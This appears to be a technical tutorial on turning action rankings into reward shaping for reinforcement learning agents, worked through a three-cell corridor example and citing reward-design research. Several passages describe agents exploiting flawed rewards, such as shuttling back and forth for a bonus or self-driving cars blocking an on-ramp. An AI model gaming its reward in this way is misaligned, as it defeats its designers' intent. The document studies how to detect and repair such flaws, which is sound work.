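# Ranked-Action Feedback in Reinforcement Learning: Turning Rankings in a Few States into Reward Shaping

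## Action rankings and the reinforcement learning terms they rely on

Ranked-action feedback teaches a learning agent by ranking its available actions from best to worst in some of the situations it can meet. Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery is at a junction in an office building, and its charger is a few metres down the passage to the right. It can go right, go left, go straight on or wait. A supervisor with a floor plan ranks going right first, waiting second because it wastes time but doesn't take the robot the wrong way, and the other two actions tied for last. This order is an action ranking, and the supervisor is the ranker. A language model with the same floor plan could also be the ranker. A ranking is partial if it leaves out an action or, as here, allows ties.

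The supervisor has ranked the actions without giving numbers, but the robot's training program needs numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. One way to use the ranking is therefore to convert it into an extra reward, add that to the task's original reward, and train the robot on the sum. How well this works depends on what we can infer about the task from a ranking, and we can see this in a very small task.

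### The corridor task

Three cells, A, B and C, and a goal G lie in a row from left to right. The cell the agent occupies is its state. In each cell it has two actions, left and right. Moving left from A hits a wall and leaves the agent in A. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and every other move gives 0. This is the task reward, which the environment or the designer supplies before anything from rankings is added.

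Later rewards count for less because a reward is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In the corridor, γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 is worth 1 if the agent earns it on the next move, 0.9 on the move after that, and 0.81 on the third move.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The state value V is the expected discounted reward from a state under a given policy. The action value Q is the expected discounted reward from taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of ways in which people can teach such agents, link the two as follows:

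Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. Every move in the corridor has only one possible outcome, so an action value there is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the cell the agent lands in.

An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted reward, and its values are written V* and Q*. In the corridor, the optimal policy always goes right, and working back from the goal gives the values. Going right in C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so V* of C is 1. Going right in B gives no reward and leads to C, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Going right in A leads to B, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going left in C also leads to B and has the same value, 0.81. Going left in B leads to A, and going left in A stays there,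 so both have a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

| Cell | V* | Q* of right | Q* of left | Advantage of left | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 | 0.081 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.19 |

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, Q − V. Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. In the corridor, the gap reflects the time lost by stepping left, which delays the goal by one move in A and by two in B or C, where the agent has to come back. The gap is slightly larger in C than in B because C is nearer the reward.

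### What a ranking in B establishes

Suppose the ranker looks at state B and puts right above left. If the ranking is correct for the optimal policy, then Q*(B, right) − Q*(B, left) > 0. The ranking establishes only the sign of this difference. Subtracting the same state value from both action values leaves the difference unchanged, so a ranking orders advantages the same way it orders action values.

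A ranking of actions omits the size of the difference between their values. In the corridor, moving right from B is worth 0.171 more than moving left. The difference would be 17.1 if the reward at G were 100, or about 0.02 if γ were 0.99 with the original reward, but the ranking would be the same in each case. Longer rankings have the same limit. If the agent could also wait in B for one step, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the full ranking would be right, wait, left, with values 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The ranking would be the same if waiting were worth 0.899, almost as much as moving right.

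The ranking in B also gives no information about the other cells. A policy that follows it in B but goes left in C will move back and forth between B and C forever and earn no reward. Even a correct ranking in all three cells would not show that a mistake in C loses more than twice as much return as a mistake in A (0.19 against 0.081), which would be useful to a designer deciding where to put the largest extra reward.

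A ranking of k actions without ties contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and research papers mostly work with these pairs. However, pairwise comparisons cannot always be combined into a ranking. A ranker who judges pairs one at a time may put right above wait, wait above left, and left above right, and no ranking fits all three. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) allow for such cycles in their model in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, a theoretical study of learning from comparisons made state by state.

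The ranker must also consider what happens after the first move. On immediate reward alone, right and left tie in both A and B, because all four moves give a reward of 0. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) distinguish such short-term rankings from long-term ones, and report that earlier work on human advice found feedback about immediate reward difficult to use. The reason they give is that a short-term preference holds only for its own state, so it cannot be traded off against preferences in other states. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later review, gives the same reason.

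A long-term ranking compares action values, which depend on the policy the agent follows after the first move. If the agent always goes left afterwards, it never reaches G from B, whichever action it takes first, so both actions have value 0 and the correct ranking is a tie. If it chooses left or right with equal probability in every cell, right has a value of about 0.662 and left about 0.386, a margin of 0.276. Under the optimal policy, the margin is 0.171. Two rankers who assume different policies can therefore disagree and both be correct.

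Wirth and colleagues regard having to know the long-term outcome of each action as the main burden on the person giving the feedback. The learner's computation is easy if that person has correctly ranked the actions in every state under the optimal policy, because the agent need only take the top-ranked action each time. Three rankings would be enough for the corridor. In a task with millions of states, nobody will rank the actions in every state, so the agent has to use the few available rankings alongside the task reward.

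One way to combine them is reward shaping, which adds an extra reward F to the task reward to guide learning. (Najar and Chetouani use "shaping" more broadly, for any mechanism that brings advice into learning, but they note that the reinforcement learning literature has mainly used it for intermediate rewards that speed up learning.) The obvious way to turn the ranking in B into a shaping reward is to add a bonus for going right there.

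**Example – A correct ranking and a harmful bonus**

The designer sets the bonus for going right in B at 0.3. An agent in B that goes right twice earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. An agent that forever alternates between going right into C and left back into B collects the bonus on every second move. Its discounted total is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy under the new reward never enters G.

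The ranker made no error. A bonus of 0.1 would have done no harm, since the shuttle would then earn about 0.53, compared with 1.0 for going to the goal. But the designer could not have worked out from the ranking how large the bonus could safely be.

### How rankings differ from demonstrations, labels and comparisons of trajectories

People can teach an agent in several other ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. Najar and Chetouani separate demonstration from advice by whether the teacher has to perform the task. An action ranking is advice under this definition because the teacher can give it without performing the task.

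In the corridor, a teacher gives a demonstration by steering the agent right three times, from A into G. This records the best action in all three cells, whereas a ranking in B covers only one. The demonstration contains no explicit comparisons, but Wirth and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, can supply them by assuming that the demonstrated sequence is better than every other. With two actions per cell, this assumption leads to the same order in B as the ranking. At the robot's junction it would not, because driving the robot to the right does not indicate that waiting is better than going left.

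A teacher uses a good/bad label to judge an action the agent has already taken. For example, the agent goes left in B and the teacher presses "bad". Najar and Chetouani call this evaluative feedback. If there are only two actions, a "bad" label implies that the agent should have taken the other one, but with four it leaves three candidates. Labels are also absolute, so a teacher may well mark both going right and waiting as "good" because neither does any damage, which loses the order between them. Corrective feedback is closer to a ranking. A teacher who tells the agent, after it goes left in B, that it should have gone right has in effect ranked right above left in that state.

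A comparison of trajectories works on whole sequences of states and actions. The ranker watches two runs and picks the better one.

**Example – The better run contains the mistake**

Both runs start in A. In the first, the agent goes right to B, left back to A, and then right three times into G. The reward comes on the fifth move and is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.656. In the second, the agent bumps into the wall three times and then goes right three times. The reward comes on the sixth move and is worth about 0.590.

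The ranker correctly prefers the first run, even though it includes a mistaken step left in B and the second run has no error there. A program that gave credit to every action in the winning run would wrongly treat going left in B as a good action.

The temporal credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve the credit, and Wirth and colleagues treat it as the main difficulty with trajectory comparisons. It gets worse when the runs start in different places. A run from C scores higher than a run from A, 1 to 0.81, only because it starts nearer the goal, and in 2017 they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. A ranking in B avoids this difficulty because both actions start from the same cell and the ranking applies to the actions themselves.

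Wirth and colleagues also describe comparisons of states, such as "C is better than A". Unlike action rankings, these relate different parts of the task to each other. But to choose an action using this comparison, the agent must also know which actions lead to C.

Researchers disagree somewhat over which kind is easier to give. Wirth and colleagues argue that whole trajectories demand the least of the expert, who can see how things turned out, whereas someone comparing actions has to foresee it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that comparisons within one state can be easy to collect because the annotator of a video game looks at a single frame instead of a full video. These claims concern different kinds of effort, looking and foreseeing, so they could both be true. In the corridor, foresight is trivial.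 In a task where the effects of a move show up a thousand steps later, a single frame would be quick to view but very hard to judge. Khorasani and colleagues did not measure human effort, as their experiments used comparisons computed from estimated action values and from simulated annotators.

Sources also differ on whether a ranking is a short trajectory comparison. Wirth and colleagues note that "right above left in B" can formally be rewritten as a preference between two one-step trajectories. Tsuchiya and colleagues state that learning from state-wise comparisons and from trajectory comparisons uses different feedback, and that neither problem directly reduces to the other. The corridor example suggests why the formal rewriting does little to settle the question. Both one-step trajectories from B collect a reward of 0, so they tie when compared by the reward they contain, and right ranks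 above left only if the ranker also counts what comes afterwards.

### Where action rankings came from

The theory of reward shaping is based largely on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the task. Rankings entered reinforcement learning separately. Najar and Chetouani list a 2005 system among those that took preferences between actions as advice. In 2011 and 2012, researchers developed preference-based approximate policy iteration, a learning method built on ranking actions state by state.

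Trajectory comparisons then became the standard. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues already described them as the most widely used type, and developers later scaled up an approach that grew out of them to train large language models with human feedback. Work on comparing actions in the same state continued, and Tsuchiya and colleagues cite three papers on it from 2023.

This line of work picked up again in 2025, under the name of state-wise preferences or state-wise feedback. In the model of Tsuchiya and colleagues, the learner selects two actions in each state it visits, observes a noisy signal of which is better, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. They proved that, with H steps in an episode, the leading term of the loss that even the best learner must expect is larger by a factor of H^(1/3) when the next state depends on the pair than when it does not. This is because the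 most informative comparisons can also lead the learner into worse states. A supervisor can rank moves from a floor plan without moving the robot, so this extra loss should not arise.

Khorasani and colleagues define the feedback more simply: an annotator sees two actions in a given state and marks the better one. Their algorithm, the Dual-Feedback Actor, trains the policy directly on those pairs. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) compares per-step and trajectory feedback for agents that must adapt to a new task from a handful of comparisons. In the per-step format, an episode of H steps yields H labels, one for each state. In the trajectory format, each pair of complete runs yields one label. Dong and colleagues argue that per-step feedback is dense in information and makes credit assignment easier. They acknowledge that it may seem to take a lot of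 effort, and recommend it for settings where a person or program can easily evaluate each decision. Their controlled experiments generated the labels from a hidden reward function, so the argument about effort has not yet been tested with human annotators.

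## Deciding whether rankings should speed up learning, correct the reward or replace it

Before collecting any rankings, a designer has to decide how far to trust the task reward. If it describes the goal correctly, the rankings should help the agent learn faster but must not change the optimal policy. If the task reward is flawed, the rankings have to change the optimal policy. If nobody has written a task reward, the rankings are the only information about the goal. A method that suits one of these purposes can be useless or harmful for another.

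### Speeding up learning under a trusted reward

The task reward in the original corridor can be trusted, because the agent should reach G soon and a discounted reward of 1 for entering G captures that. But an untrained agent receives no reward until it happens to reach G, so ranking right above left in B could shorten the search. The ranking is useful here if the agent learns the same policy in fewer episodes. The earlier bonus of 0.3 for going right in B does not meet this criterion.

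The potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues passes it. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and the extra reward for a move is:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Rewards of this form provably leave the optimal policy unchanged even if the ranker makes mistakes, though those mistakes can slow the agent's learning.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat the task reward as part of the problem to be solved and shaping as part of the solution. They therefore accept tuning a separate shaping reward by trial and error, but mostly object to tuning the task reward this way. They also describe temporary shaping for self-driving cars, in which the designer starts with a small collision penalty, so that a poor early policy doesn't get stuck at standing still, and raises the penalty to its true size as the driving improves.

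Learning may also be fast enough without help. In the 2023 paper *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of the participants added hints to the reward.

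### Correcting a flawed reward

Suppose cells A and B also have a third action, the shortcut, which leads straight to G. Entering G still earns 1, but the shortcut crosses a flower bed that the designer forgot about. The ranker wants the flowers left alone and therefore ranks the action "right" above the shortcut in B.

Under the task reward, the shortcut from B has a value of 1 and walking right has a value of 0.9, so the agent takes the shortcut. A penalty p on the shortcut in B reduces its value to 1 − p, so p must exceed 0.1 for the agent to prefer walking right. At 0.05, the agent still crosses the flowers. The ranking doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, so the designer has to calculate the threshold from the task reward or estimate it during training.

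Potential-based shaping can't do this job, whatever potentials the designer picks.

**Example – A potential that cannot block the shortcut**

The designer sets the potential to 0.5 at B and 0.8 at C, and keeps it at 0 at G because the episode ends there. Taking the shortcut from B adds 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to the reward, so the shortcut's value falls from 1 to 0.5.

Walking to C earns an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The next move, into G, earns an extra 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, or −0.72 after one step of discounting. Together they add −0.5, so the value of walking falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

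The shortcut's total is still higher by 0.1. Raising the potential of C to 10 makes the reward for the first step much larger, but the second step cancels the increase, so the total is again −0.5.

### The limit of correcting only a few states

The penalty in B works only if the agent reaches B. Suppose every episode starts in A and the ranker has ranked actions only in B. In A, the shortcut is worth 1 and walking is worth 0.81, so the agent takes the shortcut and never reaches B.

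| Penalty on the shortcut in A | Penalty on the shortcut in B | Best policy from A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Shortcut from A | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | Shortcut from A | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Right to B, then shortcut | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Right all the way | 0.81 |

A penalty of 0.15 is large enough in B but too small in A, where it has to exceed 0.19 because walking takes longer. Correcting only A moves the damage to B.

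In unranked states, the agent relies on the task reward. If that reward is sound, the agent only learns more slowly there, so a few rankings can still help a lot. If the reward is flawed, the flaw persists in those states unless the correction generalises to them from the ranked ones, so a few rankings can achieve very little.

Some flaws in a reward may not need correcting. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient training, which raises the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average. They found that a wrong reward has little effect if it applies only to outputs that the initial policy almost never produces. An agent that almost never takes the shortcut at first might therefore be safe for a while, although the initial probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. They also showed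 that an error can help when a mediocre output is likelier at the start than the best one. Training can then stall around the mediocre output, and giving that output an undeservedly low reward prevents this. Their theory covers single-step choices with exact gradients, so extending it to a corridor, let alone a robot, is a guess. Their broader point, that the harm a flaw does depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward, probably does carry over.

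### Finding out whether the reward is flawed

A simple way to check a reward is to take two runs that everyone would rank the same way and see whether the better run gets the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards, comparing a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. A designer who trusted any of those seven and used rankings only to speed up learning would have trained a worse driver in less time.

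With more than two runs, the designer can measure the agreement. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), and it accepts full or partial rankings of runs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives this formula for it:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for full agreement to −1 for complete disagreement.

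Suppose the ranker orders three runs from B, from best to worst, as walking right (worth 0.9), a detour through A (0.729) and the shortcut (1). Only one of the three pairs, walking right above the detour, matches the order given by the reward, so the coefficient is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.33.

A high coefficient is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the ranker minds the flowers only a little and ranks the shortcut second, ahead of eight detours of increasing length. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the reward orders 44 correctly. The coefficient is about 0.96, but the wrong pair is the top two runs, so the agent still takes the shortcut. Shang and colleagues similarly object that the usual accuracy scores for reward models count every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful.

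### Adding a correction or rewriting the reward

There are two schools of thought about what to do once the designer knows that the reward is flawed. One is to add a second reward as an easy repair. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) wanted designers to write a reward for the task alone and use data on how people behave to teach the agent ordinary decency. In one of their simulations, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 per step, and the 16 babies on the floor don't affect this reward. Wu and Lin added a penalty for actions that the robot favoured but people almost never take, and a bonus for actions that it neglected but people strongly prefer. The robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the simulated humans did.

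This was an easy test. The room has 48,620 equally short routes to the milk, so the added rewards could often move the robot from one to another without lengthening its path. In the corridor, the penalty has to outweigh a real loss. Wu and Lin also generated their human data with random walks that followed the right rules, rather than recording people.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes a stronger case, arguing that correcting a few transitions may be enough. Its method trains an agent on the designer's reward, compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, fits a correction to the resulting preferences, and repeats with the corrected reward. The fitting favours lowering the reward of the bad run over raising that of the good one, and discourages changes where the original reward already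 agrees with the preference.

Repeating the comparison addresses the problem of the unranked cell A. In the corridor, the first comparison would be between the shortcut from A and a reference run that walks. If the penalty there were large enough, the retrained agent would walk to B and take the shortcut from B, which the next comparison would detect too. The ranker doesn't have to guess in advance which states matter, because the agent visits them as it is retrained.

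Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with rewards known to cause unwanted behaviour. In one, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other traffic couldn't merge. The repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative within the feedback budget, including rewards learned from scratch. However, the preferences came from the hidden true reward rather than from people. In an insulin-dosing task, much longer training on the repaired reward also eventually made performance worse.

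*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. In its experiments, in simulation and on a real robot arm, this needed less feedback than learning from preferences alone. The starting rewards were mostly rough but sensible guesses, such as the distance between gripper and object. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this method on their badly misleading rewards, it did much worse than their own method. They attributed this to poor exploration, because the agent followed the flawed reward and had no reference policy to supply better runs for comparison.

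The opposing view is that the designer should rewrite the reward. Knox and colleagues condense standard textbook advice into one rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed broke this rule by rewarding habits such as staying in the centre of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The reviewers examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none stated which part of its reward was the goal and which was a hint.

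Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, apply the criticism to a grid world much like the corridor. If the agent earns 1 for every step towards the goal, its best plan is to keep approaching and never arrive. If it instead loses 1 for every step that isn't the best one, it minimises mistakes, and Knox asks what happens if the goal moves. A designer who converts action rankings into rewards by giving the top action 0 and the others a negative score gets nearly the same reward as this second one. If G moves to the left-hand end of the corridor, the old scores still send the agent right, whereas a reward for entering G remains correct.

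Knox recommends first writing a reward that measures the outcomes, then adding any shaping as a separate function. For the flower bed, this could mean subtracting 0.5 whenever the agent crushes flowers. This penalty covers A, B and any shortcut somebody adds later, without further rankings.

Rewriting the reward can also go wrong. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in some layouts of the grid. Most had scored each state by how good it seemed. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for both. The participant hadn't considered how the rewards add up over time, so the best policy under those numbers is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. Since the plain reward would have worked, this result supports Knox's warning about hints more than it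 counts against rewriting. The same mistake can happen when someone converts a ranking into numbers by intuition.

On balance, the designer should rewrite the reward if the system can measure what the ranker objects to. The rankings are still useful because they reveal the omission. Knox accepts that learning systems can't measure some outcomes people value. If no sensor can detect crushed flowers, for example, a learned correction is easier to defend, and the designer should keep asking for feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

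### Starting without a task reward

If there is no reward for entering G, an agent with only the ranking in B has no guidance in A or C. Policy invariance is not useful here either, because there is no original optimal policy to preserve. The designer needs rankings in every state that matters, or a model that extends them to new states. The designer can then learn a reward from the rankings or train the policy on them directly.

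Designers need to check a learned reward against something other than the rankings that produced it. In simulators, researchers can compare it with the simulator's own reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports alignment coefficients of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 for its method, R4, on three simulated movement tasks, compared with 0.47, 0.88 and 0.35 for PEBBLE, an established preference-based method. Agreement was partial in every case, and neither method was better on all three tasks. Outside a simulator there is no such reference, so the designer has to judge the trained agent's behaviour directly.

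| Situation | Purpose of the rankings | Optimal policy | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task reward is sound but learning is slow | Speed up learning | Must stay the same | Potential-based or temporary shaping, separate from the task reward |
| The task reward omits an outcome that the system can measure | Reveal the omission | Must change | Rewrite the task reward |
| The task reward omits an outcome that the system cannot measure | Correct the reward | Must change | Penalties larger than the difference in value, with new feedback after each round of training |
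| There is no task reward | Define the goal | Depends entirely on the rankings | A reward or policy learned from rankings that cover or generalise to every important state |

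## Choosing which states to rank, and why a few can be enough

A cleaning robot can take a wrong turn at thousands of points in an office building, but a supervisor may have time to rank its actions at only fifty of them. To choose those points well, the designer needs to know how much each one contributes to the robot's losses, which the performance difference identity gives.

### How much each state contributes to the loss

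Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and follows a policy π. The identity is:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (−A*(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The left-hand side is the value the policy π loses compared with the optimum. On the right, the sum runs over the agent's steps t, and E is the average over runs of π. Since the best action has an advantage of 0, only worse actions add to the loss, and later ones are discounted more.

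The proof uses the definition of −A*(s, a), which is V*(s) minus the immediate reward and minus γ times the average V* of the next state. When we add these terms along a run, the V* of each next state cancels against the V* at the start of the following step, leaving only V*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards.

In the corridor, an agent that steps left once in A and then goes right three times enters G on its fourth move. It earns 0.729 instead of 0.81, so the step left in A reduces its return by 0.081. If its only mistake is a step left in B, on its second move, it earns about 0.656 and loses 0.154, which is 0.9 × 0.171.

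Grouping the terms by state gives each state's share of the loss. The share is the expected number of visits, discounted by when they happen, multiplied by the average cost of the agent's choices there. An untrained agent that starts in A and goes left or right with equal probability loses 0.381 in total:

| Cell | Discounted visits | Cost of a step left | Share of the loss | Gain from correcting this cell alone |
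|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.38 | 0.081 | 0.137 | 0.087 |
| B | 1.91 | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.190 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0.154 |

A step left is worst in C, but C accounts for the smallest share of the loss because the agent rarely gets there. A designer who picked one cell by its action gap would choose C, although B contributes twice as much to the loss.

The last column shows how much the value from A rises if a ranking corrects one cell and the agent still moves at random in the other two. B still comes first, but A and C swap places. The identity measures the loss from each mistake as if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, so it overstates what an untrained agent gains by leaving A sooner. It is therefore only a rough guide to which correction will help most, even though it shows exactly where the loss arises.

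**Example – A rare disaster and a common slip**

The robot turns towards an open staircase in 0.1% of its runs, which leads to a loss of 1,000. It turns into a slow passage in 90% of its runs, which leads to a loss of 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the staircase contributes 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 to the expected loss, and the slow passage contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The supervisor should rank the actions at the staircase first. But a supervisor who watches 100 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing the robot turn towards it.

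### Most choices cost little or never come up

A state adds to the loss only if the agent visits it and sometimes chooses badly there. Turning around in a straight passage delays the robot by a few seconds, and after a little training it rarely does so. The supervisor can skip ranking actions in such places and in rooms the robot never enters.

Language models are an extreme example of choices being spread unevenly across states. When a model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over many possible tokens and close to 0 when one token is almost certain. They used over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, generated while working on competition mathematics.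 About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. (An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 in natural logarithms.) The uncertain tokens were often words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however" or "suppose", while the near-certain ones mostly completed a word or a formula.

These figures measure how often the model has a real choice, but a model can be wrong even when it is certain. Some tasks also lack this concentration. If the robot has to cross a 200-step walkway without a railing, it has to take every step on every run, and every mistake has serious consequences. A few rankings would be enough only if the rankings for one step also applied to others.

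### The task reward can settle the unranked states

An agent that starts in A and moves at random takes 12 moves on average to reach G and earn its first reward. If a ranking makes it go right in B, the average falls to 6. A ranking in C alone would reduce the average to 7, and one in A alone would reduce it to 9. Each arrival at G raises the estimated value of going right in C, and this increase spreads back to B and then A, so the agent can learn which way to move in the remaining cells without a ranker.

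A learner without a task reward doesn't have this help. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) studies a teacher who controls the rewards of a student. The student uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a separate running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The paper proves that in the worst case, even a teacher who can put the student in any state and dictate its action needs S steps, where S is the number of states. If the student chooses its own actions, the teacher needs S(A − 1) steps, where A is the number of actions per state. A task with 1,000 states and four actions could take 1,000 steps to teach in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

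In that worst case, the student starts with a wrong action ranked first in every state, and only the teacher's rewards can correct this. The result therefore shows how much a designer who ranks only a few states relies on a sound task reward.

### Rankings can carry over through shared features

Rankings can also save work by telling the agent about states that the ranker never saw. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of bottles the robot picks up. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, showed what a correct ranking then implies about the weights. If action a is optimal in state s and action b is not, then:

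w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Here w is the list of weights, and Φ(s, a) lists the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. (This Φ is unrelated to the potential in reward shaping.) The inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half and rules out one side.

The corridor has a single feature, entering G, with weight w. Ranking right above left in A gives 0.081w > 0, and the same ranking in B gives 0.171w > 0. Both reduce to w > 0, so one ranking in any cell determines the rankings in all three cells, as long as the agent can work out where its moves lead.

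**Example – Two rankings for a whole building**

The robot earns w₁ for picking up a bottle and w₂ for a can. At each of two junctions, its options differ only in what it picks up. At the first, the ranker puts a bottle above a can, so w₁ > w₂. At the second, the ranker puts two cans above a bottle, so w₁ < 2w₂.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's choices, so each possible reward corresponds to a direction on a circle. The first ranking leaves 180 of the 360 degrees, and the second leaves about 18.

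The robot can now choose correctly between three bottles and two cans, or between one bottle and five cans, anywhere in the building. It cannot yet choose between two bottles and three cans, because the right choice depends on whether w₁ is more than 1.5w₂.

The second ranking in this example was unusually informative. If every remaining direction was equally likely, the ranker had only a 10% chance of putting the two cans first, and the opposite answer would have left 162 degrees. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. That is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates, so picking one reward out of 1,000 takes about ten comparisons at best. The designer gets close to this limit by asking questions that split the remaining candidates evenly. For example,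 a designer who knows from the start that both weights are positive has 45 degrees left after the first ranking, and the second question splits those into 27 and 18.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that comparisons chosen at random also shrink the set of possible rewards, exponentially on average. Ranking the poor options, which a demonstration leaves out, helps too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons of trajectories leave strictly fewer possible rewards than demonstrations do, as long as the order of some trajectories doesn't already follow from the demonstrations.

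Brown and colleagues used these inequalities to test finished agents, and their results suggest how few comparisons a simple task requires. In a grid world with a goal, ordinary cells and water, two trajectory comparisons were enough to verify any agent that maximises a reward made up of those three features. In a driving simulator, where a simulated person supplied the answers, one test classified every reward correctly with six questions that the program had selected from 100 comparisons. A pilot study with real people produced a test that was 72% accurate.

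All of this depends on having the right features. If the ranker cares whether a bottle is somebody's unfinished drink and no feature records that, the rankings may contradict one another or lead to the wrong weights. Comparisons can also determine only the weights that affect the difference between the options, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If no ranking involves broken glass, the robot has no basis for choosing between glass and a longer route.

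### Rules for choosing states

Researchers have proposed several rules for picking states, or for picking comparisons more generally:

| Rule | Formula | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of action values | max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) > t | Action values |
| Critical states | Q*(s, best action) − average of Q*(s, a) > t | Optimal action values |
| Policy entropy | −Σ π(s, a) · log π(s, a) | The agent's current policy |
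| Disagreement (information gain) | H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction) | Several reward models |
| Visit frequency | N(s) ÷ Σ N(s′) | A record of the agent's runs |
| Set cover | The fewest states whose rankings imply all the others | The optimal policy and the features |

In these formulas, t is a threshold that the designer sets, π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, H is entropy, and N(s) is the number of times s appears in the record.

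Spread measures the value lost by choosing the worst action in a state, while the critical-states formula measures the average value lost by choosing at random. Suppose a state has four actions worth 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0. The spread is 1, the critical-states formula gives about 0.26, and the action gap, the difference between the best two actions, is only 0.01. An agent that already avoids the worst action loses at most 0.02 here, but a rule that uses the spread would have this state ranked first.

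Both rules need the values the agent is trying to learn. A designer who knew Q* could read off the best action in every state and wouldn't need a ranker. The agent's own estimates are least reliable when rankings would help most. In the corridor, an agent whose estimates start at 0 keeps them all at 0 until it first enters G, so the spread is 0 in every cell.

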